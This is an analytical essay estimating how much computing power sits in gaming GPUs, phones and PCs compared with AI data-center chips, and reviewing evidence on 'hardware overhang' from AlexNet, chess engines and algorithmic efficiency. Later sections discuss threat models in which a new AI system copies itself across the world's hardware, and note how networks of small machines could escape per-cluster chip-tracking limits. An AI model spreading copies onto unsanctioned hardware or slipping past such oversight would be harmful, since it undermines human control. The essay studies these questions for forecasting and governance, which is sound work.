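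Laptops have GPUs too. In *Q1’26 PC GPU shipments decreased by -7.5% from last quarter*, Peddie expects 12% of PCs to have a discrete GPU (one separate from the CPU). The number of PCs is less certain. Peddie's firm forecasts 3 billion PC GPUs of all kinds in use by 2029, and *PC GPU shipments increased 10.4% Q-Q, up 1.1% Y-Y* gives 1.2 GPUs per PC, which implies 2.5 billion PCs. To reach that number at the current rate of about 60 million PC processors per quarter, the average PC would have to last ten years. If PCs last six years, there are nearly 1.5 billion. At 12%, these two figures give between 180 million and 300 million discrete GPUs.

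Their average speed is also an estimate. In 2025, the most common models in Valve's hardware survey of users of its game store, Steam, included the RTX 3060 and RTX 4060, which do roughly 100 to 120 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The GTX 1650, also still common, has no matrix units and does about 12 trillion. The RTX 5090 does about 840 trillion, but few people have one. An average between 60 and 140 trillion seems reasonable, which puts the total for all gaming GPUs between 5 million and 21 million H100-equivalents.

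Discarded graphics cards would add little computing power. According to TechPowerUp, manufacturers sold more than 2.1 billion graphics cards between 2000 and mid-2023. If all of them still worked and were as fast as the GTX 280 of 2008, they would amount to fewer than 1 million H100-equivalents.

### Phones, PCs, consoles and servers

In a typical laptop CPU with six cores, eight SIMD lanes per core, two arithmetic units per lane and a 3 GHz clock, each unit can multiply and add in one step, so the peak speed in 32-bit arithmetic is 6 × 8 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 576 GFLOP/s. 8-bit dot-product instructions raise this about fourfold, to 2.3 trillion operations per second. Integrated graphics add a few trillion, and the neural processors in the newest laptops add 40 trillion or more, but most PCs are too old to have one. Phones vary even more. Apple's neural processor went from 0.6 trillion operations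 per second in 2017 to 35 trillion in 2023, while many cheap phones have a slow neural processor or none.

The unit counts and average speeds in this table are rough, especially for phones and servers. The middle column of results shows the geometric mean of each range.

| Hardware | Units in use | Trillion 8-bit operations per second, per unit | Million H100-equivalents, range | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
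| Discrete gaming GPUs | 180–300 million | 60–140 | 5–21 | 11 |
| PlayStation 5 and Xbox Series consoles | 120 million | 20–45 | 1–3 | 2 |
| PCs without their discrete GPUs | 1.5 billion | 3–10 | 2–8 | 4 |
| Smartphones | 4–5 billion | 3–12 | 6–30 | 13 |
| Server CPUs | 60–100 million | 8–40 | 0.2–2 | 0.7 |
| Total | | | 15–63 | 31 |

On paper, all this hardware has about as much 8-bit capacity as the world's AI chips, to within a factor of two. Phones account for nearly half of the middle estimate, but they run on batteries and, because they have no fans, slow down within minutes under full load.

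Console owners can run only software that the manufacturer has approved. The PlayStation 3 could once run Linux, and in 2010 the US Air Force built a supercomputer from about 1,700 of them, but Sony removed the option with a software update that same year. Without phones and consoles, about 16 million H100-equivalents remain, half the capacity of the AI chips.

### When AI chips overtook the consumer stock

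By Epoch AI's count, the total computing power of AI chips passed the middle estimate for gaming GPUs, 11 million H100-equivalents, in spring 2025. Using the low estimate, the date would be autumn 2024, and using the high one, around the beginning of 2026. AI chips overtook gaming GPUs, PCs and servers combined in about autumn 2025, and may have matched everything in the table in mid-2026. All these dates may be a little late, because consumer hardware was probably somewhat slower in earlier years.

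The gap between AI chips and graphics cards is widening quickly. If the average new graphics card does 200 trillion operations per second, the 12.5 million cards shipped in a quarter add about 1.25 million H100-equivalents, and many of them replace older cards. AI chip sales in the first half of 2026 averaged nearly 6 million H100-equivalents per quarter. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts shipments of Google's TPUs alone at 2 million in the third quarter. It also finds that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, while Peddie expects graphics card shipments to fall slightly until 2030.

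The comparison depends heavily on the type of arithmetic. Training usually multiplies 16-bit numbers and adds the products in 32 bits. For this arithmetic, Nvidia's gaming GPUs run at about a quarter of their 8-bit peak, while the H100 runs at half of its own. This lowers the gaming GPUs' total to about 5.5 million H100-equivalents.

Gaming GPUs probably still have more total capacity than AI data centers for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic without matrix units, and so would offer more computing power to an AI method that could not use those units. If 240 million gaming GPUs average 12 TFLOP/s, their combined peak is 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. An H100 reaches 67 TFLOP/s, so 32 million would reach 2.1 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, and newer AI chips have less of this capacity per H100-equivalent.

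The comparison reverses for running agents. Epoch AI's index for this work estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens of earlier text stored in memory. The model Kimi K2.6 needs 35 KB per token, so one such request takes about 9 GB, more than an 8 GB gaming card has. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, Nvidia's GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200 by this index, although its peak 8-bit speed is only about 2.5 times as high. The index is theoretical, and in a test with Kimi K3 the GB300 reached only about half of the calculated speed.

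### The world's computers in 2007

In *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (2011), Martin Hilbert and Priscila López made the best-known earlier estimate of this kind by multiplying the number of devices in use by their performance from 1986 to 2007. They found that the world's general-purpose computers could carry out 6.4 × 10¹⁸ instructions per second in 2007, and that this capacity had grown by 58% per year. Personal computers accounted for about two-thirds of it and game consoles for a quarter. Graphics processors, which Hilbert and López counted separately as application-specific hardware, already had much more theoretical capacity.

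Instructions per second convert poorly into FLOP/s because instructions differ widely in how much arithmetic they do. Loading a number from memory or jumping to another part of the program involves no floating-point operations, while a SIMD instruction on the Core i7-960 of 2009 does four. Each core of that chip did zero to eight FLOP per cycle, depending on the program. Benchmarks of instruction speed mostly measure ordinary code, which makes little use of SIMD, so they are poor predictors of how fast the same computer would multiply matrices.

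If each instruction counts as one operation, all the general-purpose computers of 2007 together did about as many operations per second as 6,500 H100s at their 16-bit peak. The true number of H100s could easily be several times higher or lower. Epoch AI estimates that AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold per year since 2022.

### Sixteen million graphics cards with nothing to do

The largest test of whether people would divert consumer hardware to AI came on 15 September 2022, when Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency network, switched to a system that needs no mining. Until then, miners had secured the network by running a calculation called Ethash, mostly on graphics cards, in return for newly issued coins. The switch immediately ended the main source of income for the cards' owners.

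Nobody knows exactly how many there were, but the design of Ethash allows an estimate. Each attempt, or hash, made 64 reads of 128 bytes from a large table in memory, for a total of 8,192 bytes. Memory bandwidth therefore set a card's speed, and a card that read 450 GB per second could compute about 55 million hashes per second. Just before the switch, the network was computing roughly 900 trillion hashes per second:

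900 × 10¹² × 8,192 bytes ≈ 7.4 × 10¹⁸ bytes per second

At 450 GB per second of memory bandwidth per card, this total corresponds to about 16 million cards. The number would be higher if the average card was slower, but some of the hashes came from machines built only for Ethash, which lowers it, so 10 to 25 million is a safer range.

The idle cards' combined memory bandwidth equaled that of 2.2 million H100s. It was also about five times that of all the A100s, then the main AI chip, that Nvidia sold in 2022, based on Epoch AI's count of sales. Memory bandwidth limits how fast a language model can serve one user, so in theory the idle cards were an enormous resource. ChatGPT came out eleven weeks after the switch, and within months AI companies could not get enough chips.

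Even so, very few of the cards seem to have gone into AI. Some miners moved to smaller coins such as Ethereum Classic, but these paid far too little to keep so many cards profitable. Many others sold their cards to gamers.

Mining rigs were poorly suited to AI. Miners often attached six or more cards to one cheap processor with little memory, each through a single PCIe lane that carried about 1 GB per second or less. This was enough for mining because the table used for mining stayed in each card's memory. A typical card had only 6 to 12 GB of memory, and splitting a larger model across several cards would have been slow over these connections. The open-weight models that run well on such cards appeared only later.

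Miners' experience and capital were easier to move into AI than their graphics cards. CoreWeave, now one of the largest companies renting out AI chips, began in 2017 as an Ethereum mining business called Atlantic Crypto. It turned to cloud computing in 2019, three years before Ethereum mining ended, and had more than 250,000 GPUs by the end of 2024. It grew mainly by buying new data-center chips from Nvidia rather than by reusing mining cards. HIVE, a Canadian miner, did try to move about 38,000 of its Nvidia cards into AI and other computing, but these were professional and data-center models, which suited the work better than most miners' cards.

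### Bitcoin's power connections

Bitcoin miners stopped using graphics cards around 2013, when chips designed for Bitcoin became available. These chips compute only the SHA-256 function and can't multiply matrices or run other programs. The Bitcoin network draws more than 10 gigawatts, but its chips can't be used for AI.

Bitcoin mining sites are valuable because they already have grid connections, and a new one can take years. In June 2024 Core Scientific, a large American Bitcoin miner, agreed to host about 200 megawatts of CoreWeave's AI hardware for twelve years. A data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its AI chips, by Epoch AI's rule of thumb, or about 950 watts per H100-equivalent for B200s. So 200 megawatts can run about 200,000 H100-equivalents, as much capacity as more than 3 million RTX 4060 cards. The owner still has to rebuild much of the site, since AI servers need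 better cooling, faster network links and a more reliable power supply than mining machines.

### What volunteers gave in 2020

Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates how proteins move, shows how much hardware people will lend for free. After it began studying the coronavirus in early 2020, it grew from about 30,000 active devices to more than a million within three months. According to a 2021 paper by Zimmerman and colleagues, who ran the simulations, volunteers supplied about 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million CPU cores at the peak. The researchers conservatively estimated the combined speed at 1.01 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, about five times that of the fastest supercomputer of the time.

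The work suited scattered computers. A server sent each volunteer's machine a short stretch of simulation, which the machine completed alone and returned. The researchers combined the results statistically. A machine that dropped out delayed only its own piece, and home internet connections were fast enough. Generating attempts for reinforcement learning has much the same structure, but ordinary training needs far more communication between machines.

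If there were about 240 million discrete GPUs at the time, roughly one in 850 took part. People were responding to a worldwide emergency, when many were at home and wanted to help, and participation fell afterwards. A company training a commercial model would be unlikely to attract as many volunteers.

### From the stock to what someone could use

Most of the cards have too little memory for large jobs. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested nine GPU models, of which the consumer cards had 6 to 32 GB and the data-center chips had 40 to 192 GB. In Steam's 2025 surveys, 8 GB was the most common size, and only a few percent of users had 24 GB or more, the minimum for joining the Pluralis-8B run. If 5 million cards worldwide have at least 24 GB and average 500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, they add up to about 1.25 million H100-equivalents.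 Most gaming cards can still hold a small model, such as one with 8 billion parameters and 4-bit weights.

The gaming cards have a combined theoretical capacity of 1.25 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Anthropic used about 1.19 million at the end of 2025 and OpenAI used 1.74 million. OpenAI rents its chips from a handful of cloud companies, whereas the gaming cards belong to millions of people, who would each have to agree to share them and who also want to use them for games. The next table applies the participation rates of Folding@home and Ethereum mining to the cards with at least 24 GB of memory.

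| Gaming GPUs | Number | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| All in use | 240 million | 11 million |
| With at least 24 GB of memory | 5 million | 1.25 million |
| The same, at Ethereum's participation rate (1 in 15) | 330,000 | 83,000 |
| The same, at Folding@home's rate (1 in 850) | 5,900 | 1,500 |

The Ethereum rate could be too low, since owners of expensive cards may be more interested in earning money with them, and a higher payment would attract more people. But many miners bought their cards to mine, so we can't infer from their number how many gamers would rent out a card they already had. Even 83,000 H100-equivalents is less than 5% of what OpenAI used, before accounting for any loss from slow connections.

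Electricity is another cost. A PC with an RTX 4060 might draw 200 watts under load. That is 3,300 watts per H100-equivalent, more than three times what a data center with B200s uses for the same computing power. Household wiring also limits how many fast cards one person can run. An ordinary 15-amp US circuit can supply about 1,440 watts continuously, just enough for two RTX 5090s and their computer.

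Licensing also limits companies' ability to buy gaming cards in bulk and install them in data centers. Since late 2017, the licence for Nvidia's GeForce drivers has prohibited their use in data centers, except for cryptocurrency mining. The restriction applies only to the software, but the cards are of little use for AI without Nvidia's drivers. Small operators rent out gaming cards, as the Pluralis runs show, but a large cloud company would be taking a legal risk and might upset Nvidia, its main supplier.

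American export rules of October 2023 require a licence to export a chip to China if its "total processing performance" is 4,800 or more, even if the manufacturer sells it for games. This measure is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. It is about 6,700 for the RTX 5090 (419 × 16) and about 5,300 for the RTX 4090 (330 × 16), so both need a licence. Nvidia has responded with slower versions of both cards for China. Lower thresholds apply only to chips designed or marketed for data centers, so they don't affect ordinary gaming cards.

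The same rules have also encouraged some diversion of gaming cards to AI. Workshops in China have moved the chips from RTX 4090 cards onto new boards that fit into servers, some with 48 GB of memory instead of 24. This is worth the effort where better chips are scarce. The new boards get around two of the gaming card's main weaknesses for AI, its small memory and bulky cooler, but they do not make the links between cards faster.

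### Why proposals to track AI chips leave consumer hardware out

Several AI governance proposals would have governments track AI chips, because large training runs need many of them and only a few companies make them. Rahman and Tajdari note that such proposals generally don't cover consumer hardware, citing Heim and colleagues (2024) and Scher and colleagues (2025). Heim and colleagues would rely on cloud companies to keep records of large customers and check what those customers do, but a gaming PC at home has no such intermediary.

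Scher and colleagues propose an international agreement that would require clusters with more than 16 H100-equivalents to be registered. It would take about 38 RTX 5090s to reach that limit by peak 8-bit speed, so the rule would exempt practically every home. This exemption would give up little control over frontier training, because 16 H100s working at 40% of their 16-bit peak would need about 2,500 years to do the estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations used to train Grok 4.

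*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) recommends excluding small-scale computing from governance measures, partly to protect people's privacy. Tracking hundreds of millions of gaming cards would mean monitoring ordinary households, and it would cost far more per unit of computing power than tracking data centers.

Many small machines could escape a per-cluster limit by working together. The GPUs in the Pluralis-8B run had a combined peak 16-bit speed equal to about 40 H100s, but they were spread over about a hundred machines, and a typical contributor's machine was far below the proposed limit. A regulator would have to decide whether such a network counts as one cluster. So far these networks are thousands of times too small for frontier training, and the largest already use data-center chips, which proposals for tracking AI chips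 would cover.

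## Did capable hardware exist before the methods that used it?

Scattered consumer hardware is of little use for frontier AI with today's methods, but methods improve. If methods have often lagged far behind hardware, the machines people own now may be able to do much more than anyone has yet made them do. Researchers can check whether methods lagged in the past by running new methods on old computers, or by calculating how long those computers would have taken to run them.

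### Meanings of "hardware overhang"

*Hardware overhang*, by the research group AI Impacts, defines the term as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody develops the software. If the hardware's owners switch it to AI, there will probably soon be many copies of the first such system. The software may instead come first, while the hardware to run it is still expensive, in which case powerful AI will stay rare for a while.

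*Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) uses the term when there is enough computing power but the algorithms use it poorly, so a better algorithm could do the same job with far fewer operations. In debates about pausing AI development, the term usually means that developers could quickly make their largest training runs much larger. Chips would keep improving during a pause, so the first training runs after it could use several years of improvement at once.

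*Taboo “compute overhang”*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, proposed that people stop using the term without defining it. Friends of the author had given different answers when asked what it meant. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post argued that this definition isn't useful, because with arbitrarily good methods very little hardware would be enough. If there had to be a standard definition, the author preferred "the largest training runs could quickly be made larger". A commenter suggested distinguishing overhangs before and after the first AI with general human-level ability. Before that point, researchers might find the right algorithm while they could still afford much larger training runs. Afterward, better algorithms might get much more ability out of the same hardware.

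A model that takes a lot of computation to train can take little to run. AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, needs about 1.5 billion operations to label a photograph. At the speed Lee and colleagues measured for matrix multiplication, a Core i7-960 could label about 60 photographs per second. Hundreds of millions of PCs could therefore run AlexNet as soon as it existed. This is an overhang in AI Impacts' sense, except that a program that labels photographs is not a powerful AI system. It is less clear whether anyone could have trained AlexNet earlier.

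### AlexNet on a computer from 2008

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates how much arithmetic AlexNet's training took. Sending one image forward through the network takes about 0.75 billion multiplications, each with an addition, and the backward pass triples the total:

1.2 million images × 90 passes × 0.75 billion × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

OpenAI gives 4.7 × 10¹⁷, presumably from less rounded figures. As a check, it also calculated the total from the training time and the peak speed of the two graphics cards. Assuming the cards ran at a third of their peak, this gives about 5 × 10¹⁷. OpenAI expects such estimates to be accurate to within a factor of 2 or 3.

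The next table shows how long the same arithmetic would have taken on older machines. The realistic speeds use OpenAI's usual assumptions of 33% of peak speed for GPUs and 17% for CPUs. The peak used for the GTX 280 is 622 GFLOP/s, which counts one multiplication and one addition per unit per cycle.

| Machine | Speed assumed | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| GTX 280 graphics card (2008) | 364 GFLOP/s, measured in matrix multiplication | 15 days |
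| GTX 280 | 205 GFLOP/s, realistic | 27 days |
| Core i7-960 CPU (2009) | 94 GFLOP/s, measured in matrix multiplication | 58 days |
| Core i7-960 | 17 GFLOP/s, realistic | 10 months |
| ASCI Red, the fastest supercomputer of 1997 | about 1,070 GFLOP/s, measured in a standard matrix benchmark | 5 days |

By these figures, a gaming PC could have done the arithmetic four years before AlexNet. A supercomputer could have done it 15 years before, if programmers had managed to divide the network efficiently among its thousands of processors. An ordinary CPU would have been practical only with very well-tuned software.

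Developing a new method also takes more computation than a single training run. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) notes that its figures cover only the final run, although researchers often train a system many times to find good settings. Ten trial runs on one GTX 280 would have taken between five and nine months.

### How little of their hardware researchers used

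Sevilla and colleagues estimated the computation used to train 123 important machine-learning systems published since 1952. Until about 2010, that computation doubled roughly every 20 months, about as fast as computers improved. After that, it doubled about every six months.

Their trend for the earlier period ends at about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. A GTX 280 could do that much arithmetic in about nine minutes at its measured matrix speed, and a Core i7-960 could do it in 35. AlexNet took more than 2,000 times as much. The trend is a rough fit to only 19 systems, and OpenAI considers its estimates for systems from before 2012 reliable only to within a factor of ten. Researchers often waited days for results, because they used old machines or their programs used new ones badly. Even so, a typical experiment of the time needed only a small fraction of what a good PC could do in two weeks.

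This unused capacity explains some of the fast growth that followed. The two GTX 580 cards that trained AlexNet had about five times the peak speed of one GTX 280, so faster chips account for only a small part of a 2,000-fold increase. Most of the increase came from using the available hardware better and for longer.

### What was missing in 2008

The most obvious thing missing was data. The first version of ImageNet came out in 2009, and the contest with about 1.2 million labelled training images began in 2010. A network of AlexNet's size would have memorized a much smaller collection, so for two of the four years there were also too few labelled photographs to make good use of the hardware.

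Training techniques mattered as well. In a small test by Krizhevsky and colleagues, learning took six times as long with the usual smooth function f as with the one they chose. At that ratio, 15 days of training on the GTX 280 would have taken three months. Their technique of randomly switching off units was also new in 2012. Neither technique required better hardware, but researchers needed many experiments to find out what worked, and each one took longer on slower hardware.

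Software was scarce too. CUDA was only a year old in 2008, and anyone who wanted to train a large image network on a graphics card had to write the central routines first.

Memory would have been another nuisance, because the GTX 280 had only 1 GB. AlexNet's weights, their gradients and the running averages used in training take up about 720 MB, which leaves little room for each image's intermediate results. A researcher in 2008 would have needed smaller batches, several cards or a smaller network. A smaller network might have been good enough, since the version of AlexNet with half as many filters had an error rate only 1.2 percentage points higher. A PC with an i7-960 and 6 GB of main memory could have held the whole network but would have taken months to train it.

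Finally, few people expected a large network to be worth the effort. The winners of the 2010 and 2011 ImageNet contests relied on features designed by people. Cireşan and colleagues won smaller image-recognition contests in 2011 with networks trained on graphics cards. Before results like these, a researcher would have had to spend months writing software for a method most experts thought inferior.

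### Later methods on the same photographs

Researchers have since found ways to train a network to AlexNet's accuracy with much less arithmetic. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained a series of image networks and recorded how many operations each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet. By 2019 the best network, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet. It did half as much arithmetic per pass through the images and needed 22 times fewer passes.

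The factor depends on details of the test. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if training had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) smoothly for every network except AlexNet. This often made the measured gain two to four times as large.

With 44 times less arithmetic, training would take the GTX 280 about 8 hours at its matrix speed and the i7-960 about 32. Both would take longer in practice, because part of EfficientNet's saving comes from connecting its units more sparsely. It therefore does fewer operations with each number it reads, and memory bandwidth limits its speed sooner. A researcher in 2008 could have trained the finished design but would have had trouble finding it, because its designers used an automatic search over many candidate networks,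 which takes a great deal of computing power.

### A digit reader from 1989

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a network with 9,760 parameters to read handwritten digits from postal codes. Training on 7,291 images of 16 × 16 pixels took three days on a Sun workstation. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, repeated the work on his laptop's CPU in about 90 seconds, nearly 3,000 times as fast. He also tested modern methods on the same task.

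The original images appear to be lost, so he shrank images from MNIST, a later collection. His copy misread 82 of 2,007 test digits, where the original had misread 102. He then added modern techniques one by one:

| Version | Test errors |
|---|---|
| Copy of the 1989 method, 23 passes | 82 |
| Modern error measure for choosing among ten digits | 87 |
| Modern training method (AdamW) | 72 |
| Images randomly shifted by up to one pixel, 60 passes | 43 |
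| Random switching off of units and a simpler function f, 80 passes | 32 |
| Copy of the 1989 method with 50,000 training images, 100 passes | 54 |
| All the modern techniques with 50,000 training images | 24 |

Modern techniques removed about 60% of the errors without a larger network or more labelled images. The extra passes would have lengthened training on the Sun from 3 days to between 10 and 12, which was still practical in 1989. In this case, better methods could have noticeably improved the results on an existing machine.

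Karpathy then ran out of easy improvements. A transformer this small could not match the old kind of network. Techniques such as residual connections, which let signals skip layers, help mainly in much larger networks. More data did help, but people would have had to label it, and 100 passes through 50,000 images would have taken the Sun about three months. He concluded that in 1989 he would soon have needed a bigger computer.

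### Chess on a 486

Chess programs offer another test, because the Elo rating measures playing strength on a single scale. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, rated about 2,850. Deep Blue had 30 processors and 480 special chess chips. Hippke investigated how slow a computer could be and still reach that rating with Stockfish 8, a free chess program from 2016.

A chess program looks ahead by examining a tree of possible positions, so Hippke imitated slower machines by limiting the number of positions instead of using old computers. Slowed versions of Stockfish played about 10,000 games against one another and against older programs. Hippke then used published benchmarks to work out which year's computers could examine the same number of positions in a tournament game.

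By this method, Stockfish reached Kasparov's level on a 100 MHz Intel 486, a desktop chip from 1994. The gap between Stockfish and the PC programs of the time peaked at slightly more than ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power. The gap was smaller on even older machines because no algorithm can do much with very few operations.

The simulated 486 had 1 GB of memory, which Hippke acknowledged was almost unheard of at the time. Correcting this would probably shorten the gap by less than a year. In 2021 Hippke repeated the analysis with documented speeds for old processors. The curve changed somewhat, but the estimate stayed at about ten years. In this analysis, halving the thinking time lowered Stockfish's rating by only 14 points on a modern PC, but by far more on a very slow one.

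The experiment measures only how well a finished program runs. Stockfish's developers had tested their changes in millions of games on volunteers' computers, and nobody could have done that in 1994. Neural networks also did less well on the old hardware. Leela Chess Zero, which uses one to judge positions, needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish to reach a rating of 3,000 on a Pentium from the 1990s.

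Some other kinds of software have improved even faster than chess programs. Programs for mixed integer programming, which companies use to plan production and schedules, became about 500,000 times as fast over 20 years on fixed hardware, while Moore's law gave a factor of about 1,500. Hernandez and Brown, who report these figures, point out that the benchmark's designer ran a company selling such programs. They also cite a 2013 study by Katja Grace of fields including chess, Go and physics simulations. She found that better algorithms contributed between 50% and about 100% as much as better hardware. She considered this optimistic, because people tend to measure progress where it is fast.

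### Gains that appear only at large scale

By a widely cited estimate from Ho and colleagues, training a language model to a given quality took 22,000 times less computation in 2023 than in 2012. If that held at every scale, an old graphics card running modern methods could replace a large cluster running the methods of 2012.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigated the sources of the 22,000-fold gain by removing modern techniques from a small transformer and measuring how much more computation it then needed. Most changes reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of 2. Multiplying the separate effects gave a 21.7-fold gain, but all the changes together, including the switch to transformers, gave only 7.9-fold. Including other studies' estimates for better data, better ways of cutting text into tokens and mixture-of-experts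 models brought the total to about 76-fold.

Most of the remaining gain depended on scale. Before transformers, the leading language models were LSTMs, which read a text one token at a time and update a running summary. Both kinds of network make fewer errors with more training, but the transformer improves faster. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation to match a transformer at a fairly poor level of prediction, and 29 times as much at a better level.

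A small difference in how fast two networks improve with training can produce a large gap in the computation they require. Suppose that ten times as much training computation cuts a transformer's avoidable error by 21% and an LSTM's by 17%. If the transformer's training computation grows 10,000-fold, the LSTM's must grow about 100,000-fold to keep up.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their measured curves to about 10²² FLOP, which they took as the usual training computation of a notable model in 2023, and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. The switch to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more data contributed another factor of 3.7. Both matter mainly in large runs. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over ten years might be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware gain they attribute to Moore's law over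 the same length of time.

An old computer is much closer to the small end of this range. The GTX 280 could do 10¹⁶ operations in less than eight hours, and about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ in two weeks. Methods from 2023 would therefore probably have made it tens of times more useful for language models, rather than thousands of times.

The exact numbers are uncertain. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation to 2023 spans a factor of about a million in computation, so a small error in the LSTM's curve would change the result considerably. Better tuning might also make LSTMs look less wasteful. The study counts operations but doesn't account for how fast hardware performs them. GPUs are far better suited to training transformers, which can process all the tokens of a text at once, than LSTMs, which process them one at a time.

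The experiments also cover only methods that researchers adopted, mostly because they worked well in large models. Far fewer people have looked for the best way to use 10¹⁶ operations, so better methods for small machines may remain undiscovered. Conversely, Gundlach and colleagues point out that researchers may overlook methods that help only at large scale until they have enough computing power to test them.

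### Pauses and catch-up in other technologies

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) looked for overhangs outside computing. It used the term as it is commonly used in debates about a pause, where progress stops for outside reasons while an important input, such as chips, keeps improving, and progress then catches up quickly. The search drew on two data collections, one with 135 entries and one with 21 case studies, and found no good example in several hundred graphs.

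The closest example was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and did not significantly resume until 1963, when a car broke the record using a jet engine, which engineers had meanwhile developed for aircraft. The record then rose very fast for two years but never quite returned to its earlier trend. Private buyers could not easily get jet engines until after 1958, so the engines had been available for about five years before one was used to break the record. Few people were trying to break it, and AI Impacts suggests that somebody would have used a jet engine sooner if the record had mattered more.

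Progress in optical fibres came closest to the expected curve, pausing and then quickly returning to the trend. The cause was technical, because the next generation of cables needed three changes at once and progress was slow until engineers had all three. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts as new designs replaced old ones. Americans drank less alcohol after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper, although AI Impacts found no data on production costs.

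The post also suggests why catch-up growth is rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, and investors and skilled people move elsewhere while it lasts. The input may also improve more slowly if the banned industry was one of its main buyers, as AI is for GPUs.

These cases are fairly strong evidence against assuming that AI would catch up quickly after a government pause. They are weaker evidence about whether a new method could suddenly make better use of existing machines. No outside event held neural networks back before 2012, so they would not have qualified as an example in this search. Their history is more like that of optical fibres, because data, training techniques and software all had to be ready before the hardware was useful.

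### About ten years of hardware progress

The measured gains from better methods on small or old hardware range from about 20-fold to 1,000-fold. If hardware doubles in speed every two years, the 20-fold gain for small language models equals about 9 years of hardware progress, and the 44-fold gain for image networks equals about 11. The chess gap of 100-fold to 1,000-fold also equals about ten years, because PCs were improving faster in the 1990s. These figures estimate what the best later method could have done. The actual delay for AlexNet was shorter. It appeared about four years after a suitable graphics card went on sale and two years after the contest's data became available.

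Researchers also took several years to use the spare capacity after AlexNet showed its value. According to OpenAI, most notable training runs between 2012 and 2014 used one to eight GPUs, because few researchers had software for more. From 2014 to 2016, large runs used 10 to 100 GPUs, and adding more brought little benefit until new methods made it easier to divide the work. In 2017 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero used about 300,000 times as much computation as AlexNet. By then the largest training runs used hardware that cost millions of dollars, including chips designed for AI, so the gaming cards people already owned had mattered mainly at the start.

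## Would a new AI system find enough hardware waiting for it?

Newer methods have made old computers tens or hundreds of times more useful for some tasks. Several writers expect a similar but much larger gain when someone first writes software for human-level AI. If the world then has far more computing power than one such system needs, its developer could have a great many copies working within days.

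### Software as the last obstacle

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examines a forecast by several well-known AI researchers. They expected cheap computers to exceed the human brain's processing power within a few decades, and software to match human ability within another twenty years. Human-level AI would then probably exist before 2060.

It is doubtful that progress in hardware brings equal progress in software. In *Why early singularities are softer*, a summary of a conference talk, Sandberg (2010) noted that hardware capacity had grown about a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. He suggested that AI might depend on rare ideas, which ten times as many researchers would not find ten times as fast.

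What happens after the first human-level AI depends on whether hardware or software was the last obstacle to building it. If it was hardware, the first system will run on the largest computer its developers can afford, with little capacity left for more copies. The number of copies can then grow only as fast as people build computers. If it was software, hardware will already be better than the system needs, so the developers can run many copies at once, or run one copy much faster than a person thinks. There would be more spare hardware if the breakthrough came later, so Shulman and Sandberg expected human-level AI to bring more gradual change if it came early than if it came late.

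Salamon (2011) pointed out that a program can move to any faster computer, unlike a brain, which works at a fixed rate. In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon added that AIs copied across the world's hardware might soon outnumber people. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a hardware overhang as one reason the step from human-level to far more capable AI could be fast.

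With current methods, training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so even developers who spend everything they have on hardware end up with enough to run many copies. The overhang argument therefore has two versions today: either the machines that trained the model go on to run it, or somebody finds a much more efficient design that runs on ordinary computers.

### From a training fleet to a running fleet

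Let N be the number of parameters in a model and D the number of tokens it trains on. By the usual rule, training takes about 6ND FLOP and generating a token takes about 2N. In the time it needed for training, the same fleet of chips could therefore generate

6ND / 2N = 3D tokens

The size of the model cancels out, even for a mixture-of-experts model, where N is the number of active parameters in both cases. Suppose that D is 15 trillion tokens and training takes 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The fleet can then generate 45 trillion tokens in that time, or about 5.2 million per second. That is enough to run about 100,000 copies at 50 tokens per second each.

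devrandom (2024), in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, arrived at a much higher number. The example was Meta's Llama 3 70B, which the company trained on a cluster of about 24,000 H100s. Each H100 can generate about 2,000 tokens per second with this model if it serves many users at once:

24,000 × 2,000 / 40 = 1.2 million copies at 40 tokens per second

devrandom assumed that the same ratios would hold for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.

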